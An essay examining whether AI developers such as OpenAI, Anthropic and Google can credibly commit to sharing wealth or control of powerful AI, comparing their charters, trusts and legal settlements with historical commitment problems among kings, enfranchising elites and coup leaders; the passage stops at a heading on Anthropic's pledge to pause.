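# Can AI developers' promises to share or give up power be believed?

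## What have AI developers promised to share or give up?

Several companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have promised to share the wealth it creates, to put the technology under independent control, or to let the public help decide how they use it. The best-known promises come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They date back to 2018 and range from a paragraph on a website to an agreement that a state attorney general can enforce in court.

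Both companies have grown enormously in that time. OpenAI's for-profit arm had around 100 employees in 2019, when OpenAI announced a limit on what its investors could earn. OpenAI is now reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and may list its shares as early as 2027. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company ended the day worth about $1.3 trillion.

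### Who gives the instructions

OpenAI says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Even if a developer built such a system and it reliably followed instructions, people would still have to decide what to use it for. They disagree deeply about what a good future looks like, and a wrong answer built into the system could be hard to reverse. A developer may therefore sensibly choose to make the system follow instructions and postpone the question of what future to aim for, rather than build in one answer.

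But until somebody returns to that question, the system serves whoever instructs it. The *controller* is whoever decides what a powerful AI system does, whether that is a company's leaders, its board, its owners or a government. *Interim power* is the power a controller holds after very capable, instruction-following AI arrives and before any lasting arrangement for governing it is in place. The *handover* is the moment when a controller passes on the control or wealth it promised.

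Interim power might be modest. If half a dozen firms had comparable systems, no single controller could do much with its own, and if legislatures acted early, the interim would be short. But a controller with a long lead could direct a large share of the world's research and collect the profits. It could also influence the politics that must produce any lasting arrangement, and so help decide how long the interim lasts. In that case, whether it hands over power matters a great deal.

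Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, describes the danger in similar terms in *Our principles*. He prefers a future in which people hold power in a decentralized way to one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. He proposes both giving everyone access to AI and having democratic processes settle the key decisions about it, so that they are "not just made by AI labs". Access alone would not decentralize control, because a company can serve a billion users and still decide by itself what its system refuses to do, what it costs and what the next one learns. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* lists governments and individuals, as well as companies, among those in whose hands power could concentrate.

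Anthropic uses an economic argument to explain why an AI developer needs some added restraint. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its conduct affects them. The general public has no contract with the company and so can't bargain, even though it has the most at stake. Anthropic expects AI's effects on outsiders to be unprecedentedly large, from national security risks to gains in human health.

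### Money, control and restraint

AI developers have made three kinds of promises: to share money, to share control, and not to use power they keep.

OpenAI's profit cap was a promise to share money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' capital. Under the terms described in OpenAI (2019), first-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

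*The Windfall Clause*, published in 2020 by GovAI, an institute that studies the governance of AI, proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits. GovAI names no firm that has signed such a commitment. One advantage of this kind of promise is that an accountant can check whether a firm has kept it. However, it costs the firm nothing unless the firm succeeds on a scale that few companies ever reach.

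In 2023 Anthropic promised to give control of its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees would elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. The trust now elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But the seven co-founders, through a company they own, hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's listing, *Form S-1* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

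A developer can promise to share profits or control without promising both. The special share held by Anthropic's trust carries no claim on the company's profits, whereas OpenAI's 2019 design gave its nonprofit both the excess profits and the final say. Under a windfall clause, a firm could pay out a fortune and still make every decision itself.

The OpenAI Charter of 2018 is the standard example of a promise of restraint. In it, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first and help it instead. A promise to avoid misusing power transfers nothing, so there is no payment to audit or vote to count. Whether OpenAI has avoided such uses depends on what "unduly" means, which the Charter does not define.

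### The legal forms

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three companies resolve tensions in favour of financial interest. If this is right, legal form matters less than the companies suggest, but it still determines who can object and what an objection can achieve.

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect a board of directors, which picks the chief executive. Anthropic points out in its account of the trust that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors answer to the firm's investors. The *corporate charter*, called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware, is the founding document a company files with the state. It sets the company's purpose, its classes of stock and the votes each class carries.

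The OpenAI Charter is a *policy statement*, a text in which a company announces how it intends to behave. Despite its name, it is not a corporate charter. A company can replace a policy statement by publishing a new one, and the statement by itself has no second party who could hold the company to it.

A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's business has been one since October 2025. The law allows a PBC's directors to put the public first but gives the public no way to make them do so, which Anthropic cites as its reason for adding a trust.

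A *charity*, or nonprofit, has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duties to its mission, and its assets must serve that mission. OpenAI's charity, called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025 and "the nonprofit" before that, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. This is the core of *nonprofit control*, a charity board's legal power to appoint, remove and direct the people who run a company.

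A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to defend their own interests, so the state's *attorney general*, its chief legal officer, acts for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorneys general of Delaware and California both reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, Delaware's because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and California's because that office also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

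The parties to a *contract* can sue each other, and they can agree to change its terms. The public is rarely a party to a company's contracts. OpenAI's 2025 settlement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California comes closer than most to making the public a party. It consists of commitments to Delaware and a signed agreement with California, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in which the attorney general acts on behalf of the state's people.

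In a *trust*, trustees hold property for someone else's benefit or, in a *purpose trust*, for a stated aim. Anthropic's trustees hold a special share in the company, and the trust's aim is the same as Anthropic's public purpose.

One promise can take several of these forms. The wording of the OpenAI Charter has stayed the same, but the number of people with some legal claim on it has changed. The Charter began as a policy statement. In 2019 OpenAI had investors and employees sign agreements that its duty to the Charter came before their returns, which brought in contract law. In 2025 OpenAI told Delaware that its new public benefit corporation would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, and agreed with California to publish the text.

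Several of the promises have changed form, so the last two columns of the table give each promise's current status, or its final status if it has ended.

| Promise | Date | Promiser | Legal form | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter: benefit all, avoid undue concentration of power, help a safety-conscious rival | 2018 | OpenAI | Policy statement, with support from the 2025 settlement | Nobody outside OpenAI on the text alone; the attorneys general in part, since 2025 | OpenAI; its duty to California to publish the text ends only if both sides agree |
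| Profit cap: returns above a limit go to the nonprofit | 2019 | OpenAI | Contracts with investors and employees | The nonprofit, under the attorneys general's supervision | The parties to the contracts; the cap ended with the 2025 restructuring |
| Windfall clause: donate part of extremely large profits | Proposed 2020 | No known signatory | Contract | Whoever the contract made a party or gave a right to sue | The parties to the contract |
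| Long-Term Benefit Trust: independent trustees elect most directors | 2023 | Anthropic | Corporate charter and purpose trust | The trustees, by electing and removing directors | Trustees with the board or stockholders; under the 2023 terms, also a large enough majority of stockholders alone; founders with employees, on Mowshowitz's reading of the 2026 prospectus |
| 2025 settlement: the Foundation keeps control of the business, and safety decisions follow the mission alone | 2025 | OpenAI | Agreement with California, commitments to Delaware | The attorneys general; for the California agreement, in a San Francisco court | For the California agreement, both parties together, in writing |
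| Foundation's spending: an initial $25 billion for health and other work | 2025 | OpenAI | Public announcement by a charity | The attorneys general supervise the charity's assets, but the California agreement contains no such figure | The Foundation's board |
| Public input: democratic processes for key decisions about AI | 2026 | OpenAI | Policy statement | Nobody outside OpenAI | OpenAI |

OpenAI gave the $25 billion figure in *Built to benefit everyone*, its announcement of the restructuring. The Foundation's main asset is its shares in the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, values those shares at close to $200 billion.

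### Three tests

How believable each of these promises is depends on who can enforce it, who can change it, and whether either of those changes as the developer gains power.

Enforcing a promise takes more than a legal right to sue, which lawyers call *standing*. The enforcer must also find out that the developer has broken its promise, and must have some reason to act. An outsider could find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had broken its promise to help a rival, because they would have to know how close the rival and OpenAI each were to AGI, and whether OpenAI regarded the rival as safety-conscious. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the promise and to describe what it has done to prepare for it.

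If a company can change a promise on its own, the public knows only what the company currently intends. Altman is fairly open about this. Under his principle of adaptability, OpenAI promises to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but it remains free to change them. The California agreement is much firmer because neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Even so, a later attorney general could agree to end it even if the present one would refuse.

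The test of growth is the hardest, because a promise can do well on the tests of enforcement and change when it takes effect and still fail years later. A company worth a trillion dollars can outspend the public office that supervises it, or threaten to move. The California agreement partly addresses this by requiring the nonprofit to give 21 days' notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. Growth also brings in people whose money depends on the promise being weakened or broken. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months.

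Under the 2023 terms of Anthropic's trust, stockholders could override the trustees, but the majority they needed would rise over time. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), people who worked on the design explain that the need for commitment increases as the company's technology becomes more powerful. The idea is sensible, and few of these promises tighten the restraint as the stakes go up. How much the rising threshold restrains stockholders depends on who holds the votes. It is a serious obstacle to thousands of scattered investors, but a much smaller one to a few people who already have most of the votes and usually agree.

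## Why is a promise to give up power hard to believe?

The rising threshold in Anthropic's trust addresses the *commitment problem*, which economists and political scientists have studied for about half a century. The problem arises when both sides would gain from a promise, but the promiser will later prefer to break it. The other side expects this and doesn't rely on the promise, so neither side gains. A *credible commitment* is a promise that the promiser will still have reason to keep, or be unable to break, when keeping it means giving something up.

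Most of the research is about governments. They are a useful comparison for a very powerful AI developer because a government can often rewrite the rules that restrain it.

### Plans that stop being the best plan

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) imagined a government that wants exactly what its citizens want. They showed that even this government does badly if it picks the best policy at each moment.

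One of their examples is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there, but if people do, the best response is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never build levees, but people who expect it to do whatever is best at the time won't believe it. They build their houses, and the government builds the levees. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense.

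Their example of patents is closer to an AI developer's situation. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage them to invent. Once an invention exists, the government could make it cheaper by cancelling the monopoly, and the inventor can't take the invention back. Inventors who expect this put in less work. Similarly, a developer that promises to share the benefits of AGI may attract recruits, donations and political goodwill while it is building the system. By the time the handover is due, the developer has already benefited from most of this support.

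The mathematics is short. Suppose there are two periods, with government policies π₁ and π₂, decisions by the public x₁ and x₂, and a level of welfare W that depends on all four. The public chooses x₁ partly by guessing what π₂ will be. A planner who could fix π₂ at the start would take its effect on x₁ into account, which adds this term to the calculation:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂W/∂x₁ + ∂W/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

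By the second period the public has already made its early decisions, x₁, so a planner who chooses afresh drops the term for how the policy affects them through expectations. The new choice matches the original plan only if that term is zero. This happens if the public's early decisions didn't depend on its expectations, or if changing those decisions would not have affected welfare.

Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness isn't the cause, since the government in their model considers the whole future every time it chooses. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result can occur without a greedy despot or citizens with conflicting goals. A controller could therefore break a promise without having become corrupt, and the problem gets worse if its goals also differ from the public's.

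The government in Kydland and Prescott's example has a reason to make its promises believable, because inventors who distrust it will invent less. An AI developer, by contrast, can finish its system whether or not the general public believes it will share control. Disbelief hurts the developer only if it comes from people the developer needs, such as investors, skilled staff or regulators.

A promiser can make its promise more believable by giving up the freedom to change its mind. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why this can be worth doing. He noted that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, because few people would lend to a company they couldn't sue. He also described a kidnapper who would like to free his captive but fears that the captive will go to the police. Even if the captive sincerely promises silence, the kidnapper may not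 believe it. Schelling suggested that the captive could give the kidnapper material for blackmail, so that talking would hurt them both.

### Lending money to a king

A king who borrows money is in a similar position to the captive. He may intend to repay, but the lender has little recourse if he doesn't. In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. According to North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), James paid the first year's interest, then refused to repay the principal and demanded that his lenders renew the loan. He paid no interest for the next several years, while the lenders "agreed" to repeated renewals. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and repaid nothing until 1628.

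According to North and Weingast, a ruler can make his promises believable either by building a record of good behaviour or by accepting constraints that prevent bad behaviour. They found that the first method seldom lasted. A king who expects to borrow again has reason to protect his reputation, but if he may lose his throne in a war, he cares much more about having money now than about getting loans later. Reputation also failed when rulers found another source of money. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France confiscated that of the Knights Templar in similar circumstances.

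After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan without Parliament's consent, and Parliament could audit what the Crown spent. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new long-term loans. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697. War with France had increased the government's need to borrow, but lenders now supplied the money willingly, whereas the early Stuart kings had raised most of their loans by threats.

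These rules could have failed like earlier ones. Parliament had already curbed the Crown's powers in 1641, but after the monarchy returned in 1660, the later Stuarts got around Parliament by issuing new charters to the towns that elected many of its members. In the mid-1680s those towns returned 104 members, only one of whom belonged to the opposition Whigs, so the Crown had come close to choosing the people who were supposed to restrain it.

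North and Weingast give two reasons why the 1688 arrangements held. Parliament's supporters had dethroned two kings within living memory, so their threat to do it again was believable. The new king, William, also benefited, because Parliament agreed in return to raise enough tax to put the government on a sound footing, which let him fight France. The balance of force mattered too. North and Weingast think the opposition would probably have lost its earlier struggle with the Crown if the Crown had had a standing army.

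Historians still disagree about how much 1688 changed. Interest rates didn't fall immediately, for example. Stasavage's *Credible Commitment* accepts much of North and Weingast's argument but calls it incomplete. Giving more bodies a veto should make promises more believable on average, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A veto restrains a ruler only if whoever holds it wants to use it. Parliament had a reason to use its veto because it represented the wealthy people whose money was at risk.

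### Giving people the vote instead of a promise

Britain's ruling class later gave away some of its power. In 1832, 1867 and 1884, it extended the vote to people who could be expected to tax the rich, and they did. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% by 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites in Britain and several other countries extended the vote because they feared revolution and couldn't prevent it with promises of money.

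In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can revolt only in some years. In a dangerous year, the elite can tax itself and give the money to the poor, but it has no reason to continue once the danger passes, and the poor know this. If q is the chance that any given year is dangerous, the most the elite can offer while keeping power falls short of what the poor would get under democracy by an amount proportional to 1 − q, the chance that next year is safe for the elite.

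If q is low, the poor expect the payments to stop soon, so the elite can't buy them off. It has to give them the vote, which lets them set taxes even in years when there is no threat. If q is high, the threat keeps returning and the elite keeps paying, so the poor can believe the promise and the elite can stay in power. Oddly, a well-organised public may therefore be less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, set up a welfare state.

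Interim power looks more like the case where q is low. Legislators, customers and employees have some leverage over AI developers now, but they may have much less once a controller has a long lead. A promise of future payments would then depend on pressure that nobody could apply anymore. Sharing only a little control wouldn't help much. Acemoglu and Robinson note that if an elite extends the vote to too few poor people to form a majority, the reform has no value as a commitment.

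There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the model. First, the exact dividing line between promises and votes is less settled than the basic argument. Acemoglu and Robinson revised their original result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the revision. Second, the model assumes that the elite never tries to take the vote back.

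Another objection is that states lacked the means to tax and redistribute on this scale before they extended the vote, according to later research reported in University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*. Elites may avoid building a tax system because they expect others to use it against them. An AI developer could similarly avoid setting up a way for anyone else to instruct its systems, then say when the time comes to give up power that nobody is ready to take over.

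Acemoglu and Robinson also accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably helped extend the vote, especially to women. So fear is only part of the explanation, and some people may have shared power because they thought it was right.

### A simple condition for keeping a promise

The ideas above fit into a simple condition. It is an illustration, not a published model. A controller keeps its promise if

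gain from breaking it ≤ p × S + R

where p is the chance that somebody enforces the promise, S is the penalty if they do, and R is the value the controller places on its reputation and its conscience. The table applies the condition to a firm today and to the same firm when it is fifty times richer. All the numbers are invented.

| | Firm today | Firm fifty times richer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the promise | $2 billion | $100 billion |
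| Chance of enforcement (p) | 60% | 20% |
| Penalty (S) | $5 billion | $250 billion |
| Reputation and conscience (R) | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| p × S + R | $4 billion | $60 billion |
| Outcome | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |

The gain from breaking the promise grows with the firm because the promise covers a share of its wealth. The chance of enforcement falls because a richer firm can delay a lawsuit for years or influence the officials who decide whether to sue. Even on the generous assumption that the penalty also grows fiftyfold, the firm in the example breaks its promise. It would keep the promise only if the chance of enforcement were at least 36%. If the penalty were a fixed $5 billion, even certain enforcement wouldn't be enough, because the right-hand side would be only $15 billion.

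The condition treats a company as one person doing a calculation, and it assumes that other gains or losses can outweigh the value of control, which may not be true. It also treats p as fixed, although a controller can spend years lowering it before the handover is due. A controller with a strong enough conscience will keep its promise whatever the other numbers are, but nobody else can observe R.

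### What coup leaders did with power

Military coups offer some evidence about how people with new power respond to such incentives, because coup leaders often say they will return their country to civilian rule. In *Coups and Democracy*, Marinov and Goemans (2014) found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 kept their leaders in power durably, while most later ones led to competitive elections.

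In *Electoral Reversals*, a working version of their paper, Goemans and Marinov (2011) used data on more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001 to check whether a competitive election followed within five years of each successful coup. After 1990 one did in 74% of cases, whereas before then a similarly large majority of coup leaders had kept power.

Goemans and Marinov explain the change by pressure from foreign donors. In their model, a coup leader who tries to stay in power succeeds with probability β, and gets 1 if he succeeds and 0 if he fails. He calls an election if β is lower than the value to him of the policies voters would choose. Once the Cold War ended, Western governments began to demand elections after coups. Goemans (2014) writes in *A coup for democracy?* that donors withheld aid from regimes that refused, and that poor countries had no other source of aid with the Soviet Union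 gone. Without aid, a coup leader could struggle to pay his troops.

Consistent with this, Goemans and Marinov found that after the Cold War, countries that depended more on Western aid were more likely to hold elections after a coup. For 1960 to 1990, they found no relationship between aid and how soon elections came. Many other things also changed around 1990, so the comparison doesn't prove that aid was the cause, but a general spread of democratic ideas wouldn't by itself explain why aid-dependent countries held elections sooner.

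Goemans adds that the prospect of elections also changed who attempted coups. Plotters whose policies were unpopular with voters had little to gain from seizing power if they would soon have to hold an election, so some of them probably never tried. Goemans mentions General Salou Djibo, who took power in Niger in 2010 and held elections only after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters.

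Military rulers can hold elections and still keep power. Index on Censorship reports that Mahamat Idriss Déby, who seized power in Chad in 2021, won a disputed election in 2024 with more than 60% of the vote. Gabon's coup leader, Brice Clotaire Oligui Nguema, also won a disputed election, with 90%. Guinea's transition lasted more than four years and ended in December 2025, when voters elected Mamadi Doumbouya, the head of the military regime. According to International IDEA's *Engaging with Sahelian Transitions* (2026), critics objected that the process had excluded major opposition figures.

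The pattern of the 1990s has also weakened. Mali's army gave up power through competitive elections after its 1991 coup, but the country has been in a military "transition" since 2020. International IDEA reports that Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger all extended their military leaders' mandates in 2025 without elections. Western donors had suspended aid to all three (Africa in Fact, *Broken promises*), so losing aid no longer seems to be enough to make military leaders there give up power.

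The 74% figure can't be used to estimate how likely an AI company is to keep a promise. Coup leaders take power by force, often in weak states, while companies mostly operate under governments that can still arrest their executives. A coup leader also usually knows what a handover would involve, because the country or its neighbours have held elections before, but nobody has yet built the arrangement that an AI controller would hand power to.

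The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that what coup leaders did with power was not simply a matter of character, since as a group they behaved very differently once outsiders controlled something they needed. An AI developer that still needs outside capital and computer chips is somewhat like a government that depends on aid, but the similarity ends once the developer can pay for everything itself.

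### How a promise can fail

A promise to hand over power can fail in several ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

A developer may promise to give up power without meaning it. Promising to share power in the distant future requires little sacrifice today, so an insincere developer can make the same public statement as a sincere one. The two become easier to tell apart if the promise requires handing over something immediately, such as a board seat or a legal right that someone else can use.

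People who sincerely promise to give up power may later change their minds. The leaders of a successful developer might conclude that the world is safer if they keep their power than if rival firms and governments gain it. They may be right, but the public can't easily tell this judgement from self-interest, and leaders who have grown used to power may not be able to tell which is motivating them.

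The promiser may also lose control to somebody who promised nothing. Muhammad Naguib, the formal leader of Egypt's 1952 coup, said that the first measure would be to recall the previous parliament. As Goemans and Marinov recount, he then lost a struggle with the younger Gamal Abdel Nasser, who stayed in power. Control of a company could likewise pass to a new chief executive or owner who made no such promise, however carefully the founders were chosen.

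Finally, a controller can fully accept the promise but keep deciding that it isn't due yet. This happened to James I's lenders with their one-year loan, and the governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger still describe their rule as transitional. AI promises are especially vulnerable to this because they often depend on vague events, such as the arrival of AGI or a time when the world is ready. A promise is hard to enforce when nobody can show that it is due, so p can be very low even if a strong court is willing to act.

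### The case for believing anyway

The best reason for optimism is that generosity requires little sacrifice from people who are extremely rich. Someone who owns $500 billion and gives away 90% of it still has $50 billion, far more than anyone needs to live well. In the table above, the gain from breaking the promise grew fiftyfold in dollars, but its value to such a person might hardly grow at all. Even a mild wish to help others, or to be admired, could then be enough reason to keep the promise. If AI makes the world vastly richer, a small share of the proceeds could also greatly improve everyone else's lives.

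This argument works better for individuals than for companies. A company's profits belong partly to investors, who may have bought their shares at a price that assumes the company will keep the money. The leaders of a company in an expensive competition may also feel short of money however large it grows, and a company with computing bills like Anthropic's can find uses for money it once intended to give away.

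The argument is also much weaker for control than for money. A billionaire can give away half a fortune and keep the other half, but someone who gives up the deciding vote no longer has control. People who want to shape the future, and not just live comfortably, may value that vote more as the technology becomes more powerful. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite sometimes pays the poor generously to keep its power. A developer could likewise share money generously to keep control.

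Some leaders of AI companies chose the field because they worried about its dangers or wanted its benefits to be widely shared, which is another reason to believe their promises. A company that talks constantly about its mission may attract more people like that. This should raise R, at least among the founders. But a strong sense of mission can also be a reason to keep power, since people who think they are unusually careful will worry about handing it to anyone else. As a company grows, it also attracts people who want to run a very large company, whatever its mission. Goemans's account of coups suggests that enforcement can help, because people who mainly want to keep power have less reason to seek it if they expect to have to give it up.

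Staff and reputation can also restrain a company. Skilled researchers can resign or speak publicly, and customers and governments may avoid a company that has broken its word. The risk of losing staff is a serious restraint on a developer that depends on a few thousand people whom its rivals would gladly hire. But as with the medieval kings, the restraint lasts only while the developer needs those people. If its AI systems could do most of its research, researchers' threats to leave would matter much less, and this could happen at about the time the handover was due.

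## How have promises fared that the developer alone could interpret or change?

If nobody outside a company can enforce a promise or block a change to it, the promise depends on the company's conscience, staff and reputation. OpenAI made several promises of this kind in its 2018 Charter, and Anthropic and Google have made others. All three companies have since become far more powerful, so these promises provide early evidence of how growth affects a restraint that the developer controls.

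### What OpenAI promised in its Charter

Besides its promise about concentrated power, OpenAI commits in the Charter to using any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI "for the benefit of all" and says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must put another person's interests first, as a trustee does for a beneficiary. A beneficiary can normally sue a fiduciary who fails in that duty, but the Charter by itself gives nobody a right to sue.

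The commitment to broad benefits specifies no amount, date or recipients, so OpenAI decides what counts as keeping it. OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had begun delivering the "benefits" part of its mission through its products, and that over 300 million people used ChatGPT each week, mostly for free. Those users do benefit, but many ordinary companies give away a basic product to attract customers, so a free chatbot is weak evidence that OpenAI would share the proceeds of AGI.

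In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned" and safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. The purpose is to avoid a late race that leaves no time for safety precautions. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

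OpenAI named nobody else to judge whether the condition is met, so OpenAI decides. Suppose its leaders thought a rival had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI had a 50% chance. They could conclude that the Charter required them to stop. They could also conclude that it didn't, because the rival's lead was too small to count, the rival's safety work wasn't good enough, or this wasn't a typical case.

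Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a standard test of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can see what an organisation does, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival does badly on all three, since OpenAI holds much of the evidence and no outside body has the job of judging it. Of the six ways of governing AI that Rost compares, he considers developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, although they are the main mechanism governing the most capable systems. His ratings are one person's judgment, and he offers the patterns he finds as hypotheses.

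OpenAI has never announced invoking the clause. Invoking it would also cost far more now than when OpenAI wrote it. In its early days OpenAI had no products and no commercial revenue, and in 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. Investors now value the company at more than $1 trillion. They are paying for a business that expects to compete, and they would lose a great deal if it stopped competing.

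Keeping the promise could also conflict with OpenAI's promise about concentrated power. If OpenAI lent its researchers and computers to the leading project, that project's lead would grow and there would be one fewer independent developer. This might still be safer than a race, but it would give whoever controlled the leading project more power in the interim.

### Does the Charter still apply?

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited the company's promise to assist rivals and its profit cap as parts of a structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The cap ended in 2025. The five new principles Altman published for OpenAI in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside for a rival.

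In the closest passage, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it proceeds further. This is broader than the old promise in one respect, because it could apply even when OpenAI is in the lead. But OpenAI doesn't commit to collaborating or specify what would trigger it, and it could collaborate with a rival on safety while competing with it on everything else.

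OpenAI has not withdrawn or reworded the Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026, although Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Also in June 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles" and linked to Altman's text. OpenAI therefore has two statements of principle, only one of which contains the promise to step aside, and has not explained how they relate.

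The Charter's legal position has changed too. Investors in OpenAI's earlier company had agreed to put the Charter before their returns, and the company's partnership agreement advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to OpenAI's 2020 US tax return. Since the public benefit corporation replaced that company, the Charter's main legal support has been the 2025 settlement. An attorney general could rely on the settlement if OpenAI openly rejected the Charter, but the settlement does not specify who decides whether a rival is close to AGI.

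Altman defends changing principles on the grounds that nobody can predict how AI will develop. His example is GPT-2, a language model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) OpenAI was nervous about releasing in 2019. He now considers the worry misplaced and says the experience led to OpenAI's strategy of releasing systems in stages. A binding promise based on the fears of 2019 might well have done more harm than good. This is a good argument for allowing changes, but not for letting the company make them alone, since OpenAI could keep the same flexibility and still need somebody else's consent.

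### The words that disappeared from OpenAI's mission

OpenAI has also changed how it describes its purpose. As a US charity, its parent must state its mission in a public tax return every year, and the tax authority can use the statement to judge whether the charity still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026) compared the returns from 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

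In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, the mission is only to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

Most of the attention went to the missing "safely". OpenAI added the word in its return for 2022, although all the earlier versions mentioned safe AI in some form. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that the word was in every return before the one that dropped it, but the wordings listed in her article show that it wasn't.

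Two other deletions matter more for the promise to share AI's benefits. Every version from 2016 to 2023 described OpenAI as unconstrained by a need to generate financial return and included the aim of distributing AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. OpenAI has since removed both phrases. AGI could benefit all of humanity while giving most people a little and a few people almost everything, and the older wording would have made that outcome harder to defend.

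OpenAI gave its explanation before the return changed, in a December 2024 post about its structure. It said that it had rephrased its mission in 2019 and that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". Gioino quotes this as OpenAI's response. The explanation is partly convincing, since the short version of the mission already appears in the 2018 Charter and OpenAI still used the phrase "safely benefits humanity" elsewhere in the return for 2024. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI gave the tax authority the longer mission for years and then dropped it in a return that it signed just after restructuring.

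Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, drew attention to the deletion in an article that Mint also published, under the title *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. He argues that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it. The wording matters because, as Not For Private Gain points out, the 2025 agreements require directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions.

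The partnership agreement for OpenAI's earlier company specified "safe" AGI, but OpenAI's *Our structure* states the current company's mission without that word. As OpenAI could point out, a mission to benefit all of humanity already rules out AGI that would cause a catastrophe. But it gives directors less guidance when they have to decide whether a moderate risk is worth taking for a large benefit. In those cases, an explicit duty of safety would give an attorney general a stronger basis for challenging their decision.

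### What Google agreed with DeepMind

Google's promises to DeepMind, a London AI company, were private. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology, but it never published a list of the board's members. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would make their research more independent of Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one.

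DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale to Google, when they could still refuse it. Afterwards they worked for Google, which owned the company and paid for its research. This put them in much the same position as Kydland and Prescott's inventors. Google could reasonably argue that an owner who pays for expensive research should control it. But anyone who sells a company on the promise that it will stay independent needs to secure that independence as part of the sale, because the buyer has little reason to grant it later.

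The case is weaker evidence on whether Google broke its word, because the public never saw the ethics board's terms and can't check whether the board met them. Negotiating over independence is also different from promising it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

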